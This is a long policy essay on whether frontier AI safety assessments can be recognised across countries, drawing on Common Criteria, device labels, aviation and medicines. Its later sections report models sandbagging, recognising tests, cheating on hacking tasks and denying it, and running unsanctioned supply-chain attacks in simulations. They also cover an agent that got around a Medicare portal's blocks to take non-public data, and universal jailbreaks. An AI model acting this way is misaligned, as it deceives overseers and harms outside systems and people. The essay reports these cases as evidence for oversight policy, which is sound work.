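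It is unclear whether any laboratory is accredited to evaluate frontier models. The nearest example is an inspection laboratory run by the chipmaker Nvidia, which the American accreditor ANAB accredited to ISO/IEC 17020 in June 2026, according to ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026). The laboratory inspects "physical AI", such as robots and autonomous machines developed with Nvidia's Halos safety system, and its accreditation does not cover testing whether a chatbot would help someone design a weapon.

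It is equally unclear whether any government formally accepts a result on a frontier model that it did not help to produce.

Accreditation for frontier evaluations could begin before SC 42 finishes its test methods. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory can use its own method if it shows that the method suits its purpose. An accreditor could therefore accredit the British institute for its own way of attacking classifiers. But two accredited laboratories could then use different methods and give B scores that it cannot compare. The accreditor would also need experts who understand such attacks well enough to notice a poor one, and many of them already work for developers or government institutes.

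Proficiency tests might help. An organiser could give several institutes the same open model, with its version and safeguards fixed, and look for outliers among their results. The Network's joint tests resembled this in some ways, but the institutes did not use them to decide which members were competent.

### A case from start to finish

Suppose a developer in country A wants to offer a new model in country B. A's institute has tested the model's classifier, and B's regulator must decide whether to admit the model without retesting the classifier. B still has its 99% limit and wants an assessor in A to apply it. The table lists, in order, the documents and decisions this would require.

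| Document or decision | Who provides it | Does it exist for frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| Law that sets the limit and lets the regulator accept foreign assessments | B's legislature | None known |
| Standard method for attacking safeguards | ISO and IEC, or another recognised body | No; in development |
| Mutual recognition agreement | A and B | None known |
| Accreditation of the institute for this test | A's accreditation body | None known |
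| Accreditation of a product certifier | A's accreditation body | None known |
| Designation of the institute and the certifier | A's government | None known |
| Acceptance of both by B | B's government | None known |
| Contract giving the institute access to the model | Developer and institute | Yes |
| Permission to send the results to B for this purpose | Developer and A's government | None known |
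| Test report | A's institute | Yes, but in no common format |
| Certificate that this version meets B's limit | The certifier in A | None known |
| Decision to admit the model | B's regulator | China registers models, but after its own assessment |
| Rules for updates, spot checks and withdrawal | A and B | None known for recognised assessments |

In much of the world, a developer can release a frontier model without asking the government for permission. Even the EU's Code of Practice does not make release depend on the Commission's approval. If the accepting country does not require approval before release, its regulator makes no approval decision that a foreign certificate could replace.

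Suppose B has passed the law, the two governments have signed their agreement, and accreditors have approved A's institute and a separate certifier. Before accepting the two bodies, B sends officials to watch a trial test and asks whether A's government could pressure its institute to favour a domestic developer. The certifier's independence matters for the same reason.

The institute now runs 2,000 attacks, and the classifier blocks 1,990 of them, or 99.5%. If the attacks are a random sample of those the standard is meant to cover, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 99.1% to 99.7%, so the model meets the 99% threshold even at the lower end. If the classifier blocked 199 of 200 attacks, the score would be the same, but the interval would run from about 97.2% to 99.9%. The agreement therefore needs a *decision rule*, which specifies whether the score alone must reach 99% or the whole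 interval must. APAC's list includes existing guidance on such rules for testing laboratories in other fields.

The institute's report must identify the model version, the classifier's settings and the number of attempts allowed for each attack. The certifier checks the report against B's limit and issues a certificate for that exact combination. If the developer later relaxes the classifier because customers complain that it blocks harmless requests, the certificate no longer describes the product on sale.

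B's regulator receives the certificate and confirms that both assessors are on the agreed list, that the certificate matches the version offered in B, and that no serious incident has occurred since the test. It then admits the model without running the attacks again or substituting its own judgement for the certifier's.

The regulator may still want to see the ten attacks that got through, since all ten could be variations of one very dangerous technique. A might refuse to release them for security reasons. B would then have to rely on the institute's competence, or use an intelligence channel if the two governments have one. The agreement should settle this in advance, because an argument after the test would delay the decision that recognition is supposed to speed up.

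A month later, the developer replaces the classifier. Article 5.2.7 of the WTO agreement sensibly limits the new assessment of a modified product to what is necessary to show that it still complies. Under that principle, the institute could repeat its attacks on the classifier without testing the whole model again. If the developer retrained the model, the institute might have to repeat nearly everything, because training that improves one behaviour can change others.

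Article 5.3 also allows B to make its own spot checks. For example, B might open an ordinary account and try 200 attacks. If the classifier blocks 199, the sample is too small to prove compliance with the 99% limit, but B has no reason for alarm. If the classifier blocks only 180, something is wrong with the test, the certificate or the version on sale, and B can suspend the model and ask A to investigate.

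If B had instead declared A's rules equivalent, A's institute could have tested the model once against A's own 95% limit, and B would have needed only proof that the model complied with A's rules. That would save a lot of paperwork for each new model. But B would first have to establish that A's classifiers, account monitoring and enforcement together protect people as well as B's stricter limit does, and there is not yet an agreed way to measure that.

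## What mutual recognition in cybersecurity, aviation and medicines shows

Governments have accepted one another's assessments of complex products for decades, including some that attackers target and some that can kill hundreds of people when they fail. Their arrangements for secure IT products, smart home devices, aircraft and medicines differ considerably in how much each side accepts, and all four have had problems.

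### IT products and the Common Criteria

In the early 1990s, a company selling a firewall in Europe and North America could face separate European, American and Canadian security criteria. Six governments merged these into the Common Criteria, which became the international standard ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999. An arrangement to recognise certificates followed in May 2000, according to the Common Criteria website.

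The developer states which security properties its product has. A licensed laboratory checks these claims using a published method, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The other members accept the certificate without repeating the evaluation.

Common Criteria currently has 36 members, of which 18 issue certificates and 18 only accept them. Before a country can start issuing certificates, experts from existing issuers observe its certification body at work. Countries that only accept certificates, such as Ethiopia and Bangladesh, don't need a certification body. Accept-only membership would also suit governments that want to rely on evaluations of frontier AI models but have no access to unreleased ones.

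Certificates refer to seven *evaluation assurance levels*, from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1, the laboratory mainly checks that the product works as described. At EAL7, the developer must also supply a mathematical proof about the design. A higher level means the evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, but it doesn't necessarily mean the product is more secure.

Members used to accept certificates up to EAL4, as NIAP, the American certification scheme, stated at the time. On 8 September 2014, 26 governments ratified a reform that lowered the general limit to EAL2. They still accept certificates up to EAL4 if the product meets a *collaborative protection profile*, a set of requirements and tests that governments, companies and laboratories have agreed on for one type of product. Without such a profile, other members recognise a certificate at EAL3 or above only as EAL2, according to Common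 Criteria's *Certified Products*.

Common Criteria's *News and Events* gives the official reasons, which were that governments wanted certified products to become more secure without costing more or arriving later, and wanted evaluation results to be comparable and reproducible. A blog post from the testing company atsec, *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), gives a blunter explanation, that some countries no longer trusted foreign certificates at the levels they had previously accepted. atsec sold evaluations and was only inferring this from the members' plans. But the inference is plausible, because governments would have had little need to make comparable results a goal after twelve years if they already had them. According to the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), two members objected to the EAL2 limit when the plan came out.

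Some members have also found it hard to justify the cost of issuing certificates. Singapore left in 2015 because it could not fund its programme properly, rejoined a year later as a member that only accepted certificates, and became an issuer in 2019. Britain stopped issuing certificates that same year, though it still accepts them from others. Its cybersecurity agency said that the relevance of evaluating individual products was "diminishing" and that developers showed little demand for certification.

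As with these products, attackers look for ways around frontier models' safeguards, so a certificate is worth little unless the testers were good at attacking too. But a firewall has a limited set of functions, and experts can agree in advance on what it must resist. It would be much harder to write a protection profile for a model that can both tutor a child and break into a network. Members list a certificate as valid for five years, far longer than a frontier model stays current. Frontier models also run mostly in the cloud, and a technical group published its first Common Criteria guidance for the cloud only in February 2024.

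The EAL2 limit is discouraging for frontier AI, because testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes the kind of deep, sensitive work that governments stopped accepting from one another automatically. Smaller groups of governments may still accept such work automatically, since some European governments accepted one another's smart-card certificates at much higher levels under a separate agreement.

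### Labels for smart devices

Singapore rates the security of consumer devices such as cameras, light bulbs and routers. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers* describes four levels, each of which includes the ones below it:

- Level 1: the device avoids common mistakes, such as default passwords, and can receive security updates.
- Level 2: it meets all the mandatory requirements of ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for consumer devices.
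- Level 3: the developer considers security throughout the design, and a laboratory scans the software for known weaknesses.
- Level 4: a laboratory tries to break into the device.

Finland agreed in 2021 to match its label with Level 3, and Germany agreed in 2022 to match its own with Level 2. Both countries worked from the same ETSI standard, so the difference probably comes from who does the checking. Finland required an outside inspection. In Germany, the manufacturer tests its own device and declares that it meets the requirements, and the Federal Office for Information Security issues the label if the declaration is plausible, according to BSI (2022). (The office shares its initials with the British standards body.)

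The German agreement is also not fully mutual. Singapore can give Level 2 to a product with the German label, but Germany only simplifies the application for a product with Level 2 or above in Singapore.

Singapore has since made similar arrangements with other countries. The table follows the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*.

| Partner | Foreign label or rule | Matching level in Singapore |
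|---|---|---|
| Finland (until August 2025) | Cybersecurity Label | 3 |
| Germany | IT Security Label | 2 |
| South Korea | IoT certificate, Basic level | 3 |
| United Kingdom | Compliance with the product security law | 1 |
| Japan (since June 2026) | STAR-1 label | 1 |

The British arrangement is the most relevant to regulation, because a device with any Singaporean label counts as meeting a binding British law. For the Japanese arrangement, officials worked out which of each country's requirements the other country's label does not cover. A Singaporean product needs extra evidence on nine Japanese requirements, whereas most Japanese products need it on only one Singaporean requirement. This comparison is more useful than the AI crosswalks between the United States and Singapore, because a company can tell exactly how much work remains.

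Singapore does not let companies chain these agreements. A manufacturer that obtained a Singaporean label because it already had a Finnish one could not use the Singaporean label to apply for the German one. Without this rule, Germany would have been relying on Finnish inspectors without having made an agreement with Finland.

The Finnish agreement ended on 1 August 2025, when Finland closed its labelling scheme. A government bill published by Eduskunta, the Finnish parliament, lists new EU law as one reason. According to Traficom, the agency that ran the scheme, binding security rules for wireless devices started to apply that day, and a voluntary label with similar requirements had lost much of its purpose. By then the agency had labelled 27 devices, and about 40% of applications had failed because of product defects. Singapore had labelled more than 800 products by October 2025, according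 to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MOU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition* (2025).

A smart camera, like a frontier model, receives updates after release and can be used to harm strangers. But Singapore and Germany left computers, smartphones and tablets out of their 2022 agreement on cybersecurity labels because these devices can run any application and have no predefined purpose (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *Singapore and Germany Sign Mutual Recognition Arrangement on Cybersecurity Labels*, 2022). This reason applies even more strongly to a frontier model. An application with a fixed purpose, such as a customer-service chatbot, would be a better candidate for a label, although the label would not cover the underlying model's other abilities.

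### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, which has 193 parties, countries recognise one another's airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft if these meet minimum international standards. A country that wants to register a new type of airliner normally also approves the design through *validation*, in which its authority examines part of the design and relies on the designer's home authority for the rest.

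Suppose Boeing wants to sell a new airliner in Europe. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks the design against American rules and issues a *type certificate*. Boeing then applies through the FAA to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA concentrates its review on areas where European rules differ and on features that are new or have caused trouble before. It accepts the FAA's findings on the rest and issues its own certificate. An agreement between the EU and the United States, in force since 2011, governs this process and the reverse process for Airbus designs. For simple changes to an approved design, the second authority may do little or no technical review.

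The FAA approved the 737 MAX 8 in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees, as American law allowed. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful late in development, and some people at the FAA who needed to know did not find out. A review panel with experts from nine other aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments and had too few specialists overseeing the delegated work. Foreign authorities had relied on the FAA's findings, so their own approvals had the same gaps.

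After the second crash, other countries grounded the Boeing 737 MAX without waiting for the FAA. China did so on 11 March 2019, while the FAA was still calling the aircraft airworthy. EASA followed on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March.

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. EASA reviewed the design independently, conducted its own test flights and waited until January 2021. Chinese airlines resumed commercial flights with the aircraft only in January 2023. EASA said it would examine American designs more closely in future, but the EU and the United States kept their agreement. The crashes therefore reduced European reliance on the FAA without ending it.

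In aviation, as in frontier AI, a few companies build products for most of the world, and their home regulators depend on the companies' expertise. The late change to MCAS also resembles a developer retraining a model after evaluators have finished testing it. But aviation authorities have shared rules, long accident records and public investigations, which frontier AI mostly lacks. They also understand an aircraft's parts and physics far better than anyone understands how a large model works internally.

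Grounding an aircraft also protects a country more than blocking an AI model does. A country that bans an aircraft from its airspace is largely safe from it, but blocking Fable 5 would not stop people abroad from using the model to attack the country. A government therefore has an interest in how other countries regulate a model, even when it has blocked that model at home.

### Medicines and the 1998 agreement

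In 1998 the EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement covering six sectors. Trade officials hoped it would spare exporters repeated checks, but it worked in only half of the sectors.

| Sector | What happened |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Came into operation |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Came into operation |
| Recreational boats | Came into operation |
| Electrical safety | Stalled |
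| Medical devices | Stalled |
| Inspections of drug factories | Stalled; a new annex took effect in 2017 |

The agreement worked in some sectors, including radio interference, which laboratories can measure against fairly clear limits. But the trade officials who signed it could not make regulators trust one another. In electrical safety, the US workplace regulator continued to decide for itself which laboratories to accept. Regulators of medical devices and medicines were also reluctant to hand over decisions for which the public would blame them.

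Drug regulators inspect factories to check that they follow *good manufacturing practice*, which covers things such as hygiene, records and quality control. The 1998 US-EU annex on these inspections gave the authorities three years to assess one another, but they never fully implemented it, according to *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023), a Q&A from the US Food and Drug Administration.

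The replacement took effect on 1 November 2017, after the EU had recognised the FDA that June. By 11 July 2019 the FDA had recognised authorities in all 28 countries then in the EU, according to the Belgian medicines regulator FAMHP's *EU and US reach milestone in mutual recognition of medicines manufacturers inspections* (2019). The new arrangement therefore took 19 years to begin and nearly 21 to cover certain human medicines across the whole EU. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* (2019) reports that the FDA spent five years on its assessments and finished with Slovakia.

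The new annex, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, provides for an "equivalence assessment" by the EU and a "capability assessment" by the United States. The FDA could therefore judge whether a European authority could do the inspections without declaring the two legal systems equivalent. It could also approve European authorities one at a time, so France's approval did not have to wait for Slovakia's.

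From July 2019, companies no longer had to retest American-made medicines when importing them into the EU, according to *US and EU Fully Implement Mutual Agreement on GMP Inspections* (Brennan, 2019). The US and EU extended the agreement to veterinary medicines in 2023, and the FDA has so far recognised 18 of the EU's veterinary authorities, according to its *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*. Guidance from the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) also lets national authorities rely on an FDA inspection case by case and postpone an inspection they would normally carry out while deciding whether to approve a medicine.

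The United States and the European Union accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, but each still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. Governments could divide the work on frontier models in a similar way, by accepting a foreign inspection of a developer's security but judging the model's safeguards themselves.

The comparison with medicines is weaker for tests of the model. A factory that follows the rules should produce the same pill every day, and an inspector can sample it. A developer with excellent procedures can still train a model that behaves in ways nobody expected, so a foreign government learns less about the product from an inspection of those procedures.

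The FDA assessed about one country every two months on average. At that rate, an AI institute would need more than a year and a half to assess the other nine members of the Network. A frontier model might be out of date by then, but the institute would be assessing laboratories rather than models, so it would not have to start again with each release.

### Conditions that recur

The four records have several features in common, though they take different forms.

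| Arrangement | Shared written method | Check on the foreign body | Limit on acceptance | Means of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | ISO/IEC 15408 and a test method | Members observe one another's certification bodies | EAL2, or up to EAL4 with a shared profile | Certificates expire; members can leave |
| Device labels | ETSI EN 303 645 for Finland and Germany | Less formal | Matched level; no use in third countries | Either side can end the agreement |
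| Aviation | Agreed validation procedures | Authorities review one another's work | Closer review of new or unusual features | Any country can ground an aircraft in its airspace |
| Medicines | Rules on good manufacturing practice | Each side assesses the other's authorities | Factory inspections, not approval of the drug | Reassessment; either side can still inspect |

Every arrangement in the table had a shared method, but that was rarely enough. Common Criteria members had shared a method for fourteen years when they lowered the limit on what they would recognize. Checks on the foreign body seem to matter more as the stakes rise. Singapore could recognize a German label that rested on a manufacturer's declaration, because the worst likely result was an insecure light bulb or camera. The FDA wanted to assess every European authority before relying on its inspections.

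Governments have also been most restrictive about accepting each other's results where mistakes would do the most harm. For frontier models, this suggests starting with the protection of model weights, or with tests that contain nothing dangerous, before trying to recognise results on biological weapons. That would be a modest start, and it would leave out the results that governments most want to share.

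The right to suspend acceptance was useful in March 2019, when countries could ground the 737 MAX without first persuading the FAA that it was wrong. That right also makes it easier to accept foreign results, since a government that can change its mind risks less. But a government needs its own source of evidence to use the right. EASA had engineers and test pilots who could examine Boeing's repairs. A country that closed its AI institute because it trusted a partner's tests would have no experts of its own to advise it when to suspend acceptance.

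These conditions don't guarantee that an arrangement will last. Finland and Singapore had a common standard, outside inspections and matched levels, but their agreement still ended because the EU had changed the relevant law. An agreement on frontier models would face the same risk if one side replaced a voluntary code with binding rules. The two governments would then have to match their requirements again.

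## Whether a frontier model's safety assessment can be valid in two countries

The FDA spent years checking European inspectors because it wanted good reasons to believe their findings. A government that relied on a foreign assessment of a frontier model would need good reasons too, and probably more of them. Suppose country A's institute has assessed a model and judged it safe enough to release, and country B must decide whether to accept that judgement. The case for accepting it has six premises:

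1. People in B will use the same model that A tested.
2. A's tests measure the danger that worries B.
3. A's institute is competent and independent, and had enough access to the model.
4. A can share its evidence with B.
5. A and B accept the same level of risk.
6. If the model fails later, B will hear about it in time to withdraw its acceptance.

If all six premises are true, B gains almost nothing by repeating the assessment. B can rely on A's assessment without being certain of them, because B's own tests would have flaws too. Many governments can't test an unreleased model at all, so their only alternative to a weak foreign assessment is no assessment. B should still find out which premises are weak, since it may be able to accept part of A's work and do the rest itself.

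### Do people use the model that A tested?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By the end of the month, according to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it had corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark, updated some of its tests of whether the model behaves as intended, and added two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 29 September it also added "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works unattended all day has more opportunities to cause harm than a chatbot, so a foreign approval of Astra in early September would have been a poor guide to the risks of dots.

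Even on the same day, a model can behave differently for different users. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests from people it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and it applies stricter limits to users it believes are under 18. A tester with an ordinary account would not encounter either restriction.

Evaluators also choose to test configurations that the public can't use. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which the designers had not planted any attack route. Both Astra models solved it. The British institute had disabled their cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results don't reflect public use. This is a sensible way to find out what an attacker could do after getting round the safeguards, but B would be wrong to treat the results as a description of the product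 on sale.

The configuration matters most when the institute tests the safeguards themselves, because their strength varies widely. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbreaks extracted answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The institute also compared the effort needed to break two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness to break the first, and more than seven hours and a new attack to break the second.

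Biological misuse is among the best-defended categories. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Davies, who works at the institute, gives the time needed for a jailbreak as five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Results also differ between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four leading models. Under identical test conditions, the costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

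A second country can't fill gaps in the first country's assessment by assuming that more capable models are safer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a model's general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. A safeguard can also weaken even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers learn. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a finding from the previous year that a safeguard withstood seven hours of attack may no longer hold.

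Supporters of recognition can reply that country B should accept only certificates issued for a specific version of a model. This works for a model the company hosts, as long as the company reports its changes and somebody pays for the retests.

Recognizing another country's safety assessment doesn't work for the safeguards of an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download. Users can cheaply train the model to stop refusing harmful requests and switch off any separate monitoring system, and the developer can't repair copies it no longer controls. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026, the British institute found that this method was effective for protein models but "not necessarily durable" when someone trained the model further.

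Country B should therefore ask what an open-weight model can do with its safeguards removed. Country A's answer may be more useful abroad than any result on a closed model, because the downloaded file stays the same and B's laboratory can repeat the test. The answer can still change as testers improve their methods. UK AISI has shown that agents score higher when evaluators give them more computing power.

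### Do the tests measure the danger?

A jailbreak test usually measures whether the model answers a forbidden question. The British institute cautions that this doesn't show whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Some of its other experiments come closer to measuring the real danger. In one, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute also checked selected AI-written protocols in a laboratory.

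B would need the success rates behind that ratio. If 5% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 20% of the AI users did. If 30% of the internet group had succeeded, about 67% of the AI users would have. A government might reasonably treat these results very differently. Carrying out a protocol also takes more than writing it.

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, is a more serious problem for validity. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear harmless in tests and behave differently after release. *Sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, could also hide a dangerous ability.

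Models can sometimes learn a lot about where they are. In April 2026 UK AISI reported on an open-source agent it ran inside a *sandbox*, an isolated test environment. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

The direct evidence on sandbagging is more reassuring. The institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs that models had underperformed on purpose. It found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, though in a few cases models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently. If the monitor caught every case and the transcripts were a random sample, the true rate would probably be below about 0.11%. If the monitor caught only one case in ten, the upper limit would be about 1.1%.

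That search also covered older models, and newer ones may be harder to catch. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, and that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AISI, reaches a similar general conclusion. These findings make a transcript with no sign of sandbagging weaker evidence than it was in 2025, though they don't prove that Astra sandbags when nobody tells it to.

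Models can also make themselves look more capable than they are. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reported that all five frontier models the British institute checked for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated, and that most denied it when asked. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a wiki site and used it to exchange tips on cheating in evaluations. A government that sees only a final score can't tell whether the model solved the task or cheated.

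The tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice of test can matter. OpenAI ran the model on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, and its monitors flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Britain's AISI asked the model to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and watched for attacks that went beyond the exercise. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other AI models simulated the whole environment, so nothing real was at risk, and that the testers turned off Astra's cyber classifiers.

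The institute found more unsanctioned attacks from Astra than from Sol. Astra carried out *supply-chain attacks*, which reach a target through software it depends on, in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It created fake identities and submitted malicious code to simulated open-source projects. A government that had only OpenAI's result would think Astra behaves better than Sol, while one that had only the institute's would think the opposite. Both results may be right, because a model can behave differently in coding tasks and hacking exercises.

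The 29.2% figure is also hard to interpret because a model that suspects the network is simulated may be more willing to attack it. Evaluation awareness can therefore exaggerate danger as well as hide it. Even when a test reached the real internet, the institute couldn't determine whether the model thought it was simulated. In its technical paper on the July incident, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the institute reports 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts and says it is uncertain how far Mythos 5, the worst-behaved model, recognised that its targets were real people.

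Evaluators can respond by making tests resemble ordinary use, reading transcripts for signs of suspicion or cheating, and comparing the results with the model's behaviour after release. These steps improve the evidence but do not make it conclusive. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI updated its system card to caution that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This caution applies even more in a country whose officials did not design the tests.

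### The assessor's competence, independence and access

Britain's institute would be near the top of most lists of competent evaluators, yet its agents attacked outsiders during the July test that AISI's *Incident Report* describes. Private evaluators have had similar trouble. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) describes how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached outside systems during tests that the Israeli company Irregular managed in a misconfigured environment. (The entry comes from an online monitor with AI-generated summaries, and it does not represent the OECD's official views.)

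Such failures don't prove that the evaluators' scores were wrong, but they give B one more thing to check.

Access is harder for B to judge. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need *white-box* access, which lets them inspect a model's internal workings, because models may recognize that they are being tested. Apollo would itself benefit from such access, but the British institute's experiments partly support its argument. The institute compared monitors that read a model's output and reasoning with *deception probes*, classifiers that look for signs of sandbagging in its internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder. On a larger model with a more complex task, both lost accuracy. White-box access may therefore help an institute detect sandbagging it would otherwise miss, but some may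 still go undetected.

Evaluators also need some privacy from the company they are testing. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that, without it, outsiders can't fully trust an evaluator's independence or results. For instance, if the developer can read every test prompt, it could fix those cases but not similar ones. The model would then do well in country A's test but badly against an attacker in country B.

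Relying on the company to correct any false impression requires a lot of trust, though a supporter of recognition could argue that the company knows its own model best. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the developers with disclosing that year's break-ins, but points out that outsiders could not have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

B can check a lot without seeing secrets. It can ask A's institute who chose the tests, whether the company could block publication, how long the testers had and whether they saw the model's reasoning. It should also ask whether A's government can interfere. In September, the White House asked companies to keep new models from the British institute, so B would have reason to ask this of any country with a frontier developer.

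### Evidence that testers can't publish

For its first two years, the British institute mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The trends report then gave the public a good overview, but the institute did not aim to compare particular models or developers, and the report does not name the two systems in its jailbreak comparison. An official in country B can learn from it that safeguards have improved, but not whether the model sold there is the one that was jailbroken in ten minutes.

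The institute has good reasons for this caution. It withholds the details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse, and a weapons test or a newly found software flaw may be classified. Companies also share unreleased models more willingly if they don't expect every weakness to be made public. But B needs evidence when it makes its decision. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra for unsanctioned attacks before the model's release but did not publish the results until 25 days after the release.

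Governments can share secret evidence privately. Britain already gives AISI's findings to national security partners and international counterparts, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). B can also check A's work without taking dangerous material home. It could send experts with security clearance to read the records in A's laboratory, or give A a sealed set of its own test questions and receive only the scores. The sealed questions would let Kenya, for example, find out how a new model responds to jailbreaks in Kiswahili.

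These methods would work best between close allies. A country with no intelligence partnership with A is less likely to have experts A would admit, and it may also need the result most. Even a public report giving the model's name and version, the attempts allowed and the margin of error would be a large improvement for such a country.

### Do both countries accept the same risk?

Governments have not agreed on how much risk from a frontier model is too much, or on how to regulate that risk. The British factsheet favours letting regulators respond to how people use AI over "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules", whereas the EU's Code of Practice relies on limits set in advance. A British finding that a safeguard is adequate and a European finding that a risk is acceptable may therefore be judgments about different things.

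Two governments with the same tolerance for harm could still need different safeguards. Suppose a classifier lets through one harmful request in a thousand in countries A and B. A's hospitals install security updates within days, while B's take two months. The same model then gives attackers a much better chance of success in B. The British institute describes one benefit of strong safeguards as an "adaptation buffer", the time that defenders have to prepare before attackers can easily use a new ability. A country without enough security staff will be able to prepare less in that time.

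Recognition has never required countries to have the same attitude to risk. Under a classic mutual recognition agreement, an assessor in country A applies country B's limit, so A's own tolerance doesn't matter. This could work for frontier models, but only if B has a limit, and few governments have written one. B must also specify how to test against it, since the number of attempts alone can decide whether a model passes.

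### Reporting failures: the Medicare portal

The right to suspend acceptance, which was useful when countries grounded the 737 MAX, protects country B only if B learns about the failure. That can take a long time, as Australia's experience in 2026 shows.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of public ones, was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, run by the agency Services Australia. The portal repeatedly blocked its requests, but the agent got around the blocks, obtained public and non-public files, and wrote data to the server.

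| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach after reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a Services Australia mailbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff noticed the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability and told the national cyber security centre | 88 |
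| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public | 97 |

Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. He and Albanese were angrier about the delay. At a press conference in New York, Albanese also objected to the use of a public mailbox and announced a task force to review the incident, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force of its own, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

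Most of the delay came before OpenAI found the breach, which took up to 54 days. OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to send the email, and the Australian government took nine to pass the news to the prime minister's office. Even if OpenAI had been required to report within five days of recording the breach, Services Australia might still not have heard until 17 August, 59 days after the attack. A recognition agreement would therefore need a duty to monitor agents as well as a deadline for reports, and each government would need a contact point with staff on duty.

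Faster disclosure is possible. The British institute's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, and the institute told the public on 4 August. Its task was easier because it was watching a small number of its own tests, whereas OpenAI had to search billions of runs.

A certificate for a released model would not have covered the Medicare agent, which was not a product on sale, but the breach is relevant to an assessment of OpenAI's internal controls. If Australia had accepted a foreign audit of those controls in the spring, it would have kept relying on that audit for 83 days after the breach without any warning from OpenAI.

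OpenAI was also slow to disclose the wiki incident. Its officials had known about it for weeks before Reuters reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The company then said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

### Which parts of an assessment travel

The premises matter to different degrees for different parts of A's work. The table shows how much of it B could use.

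| Part of the assessment | How well it travels | What B still has to do |
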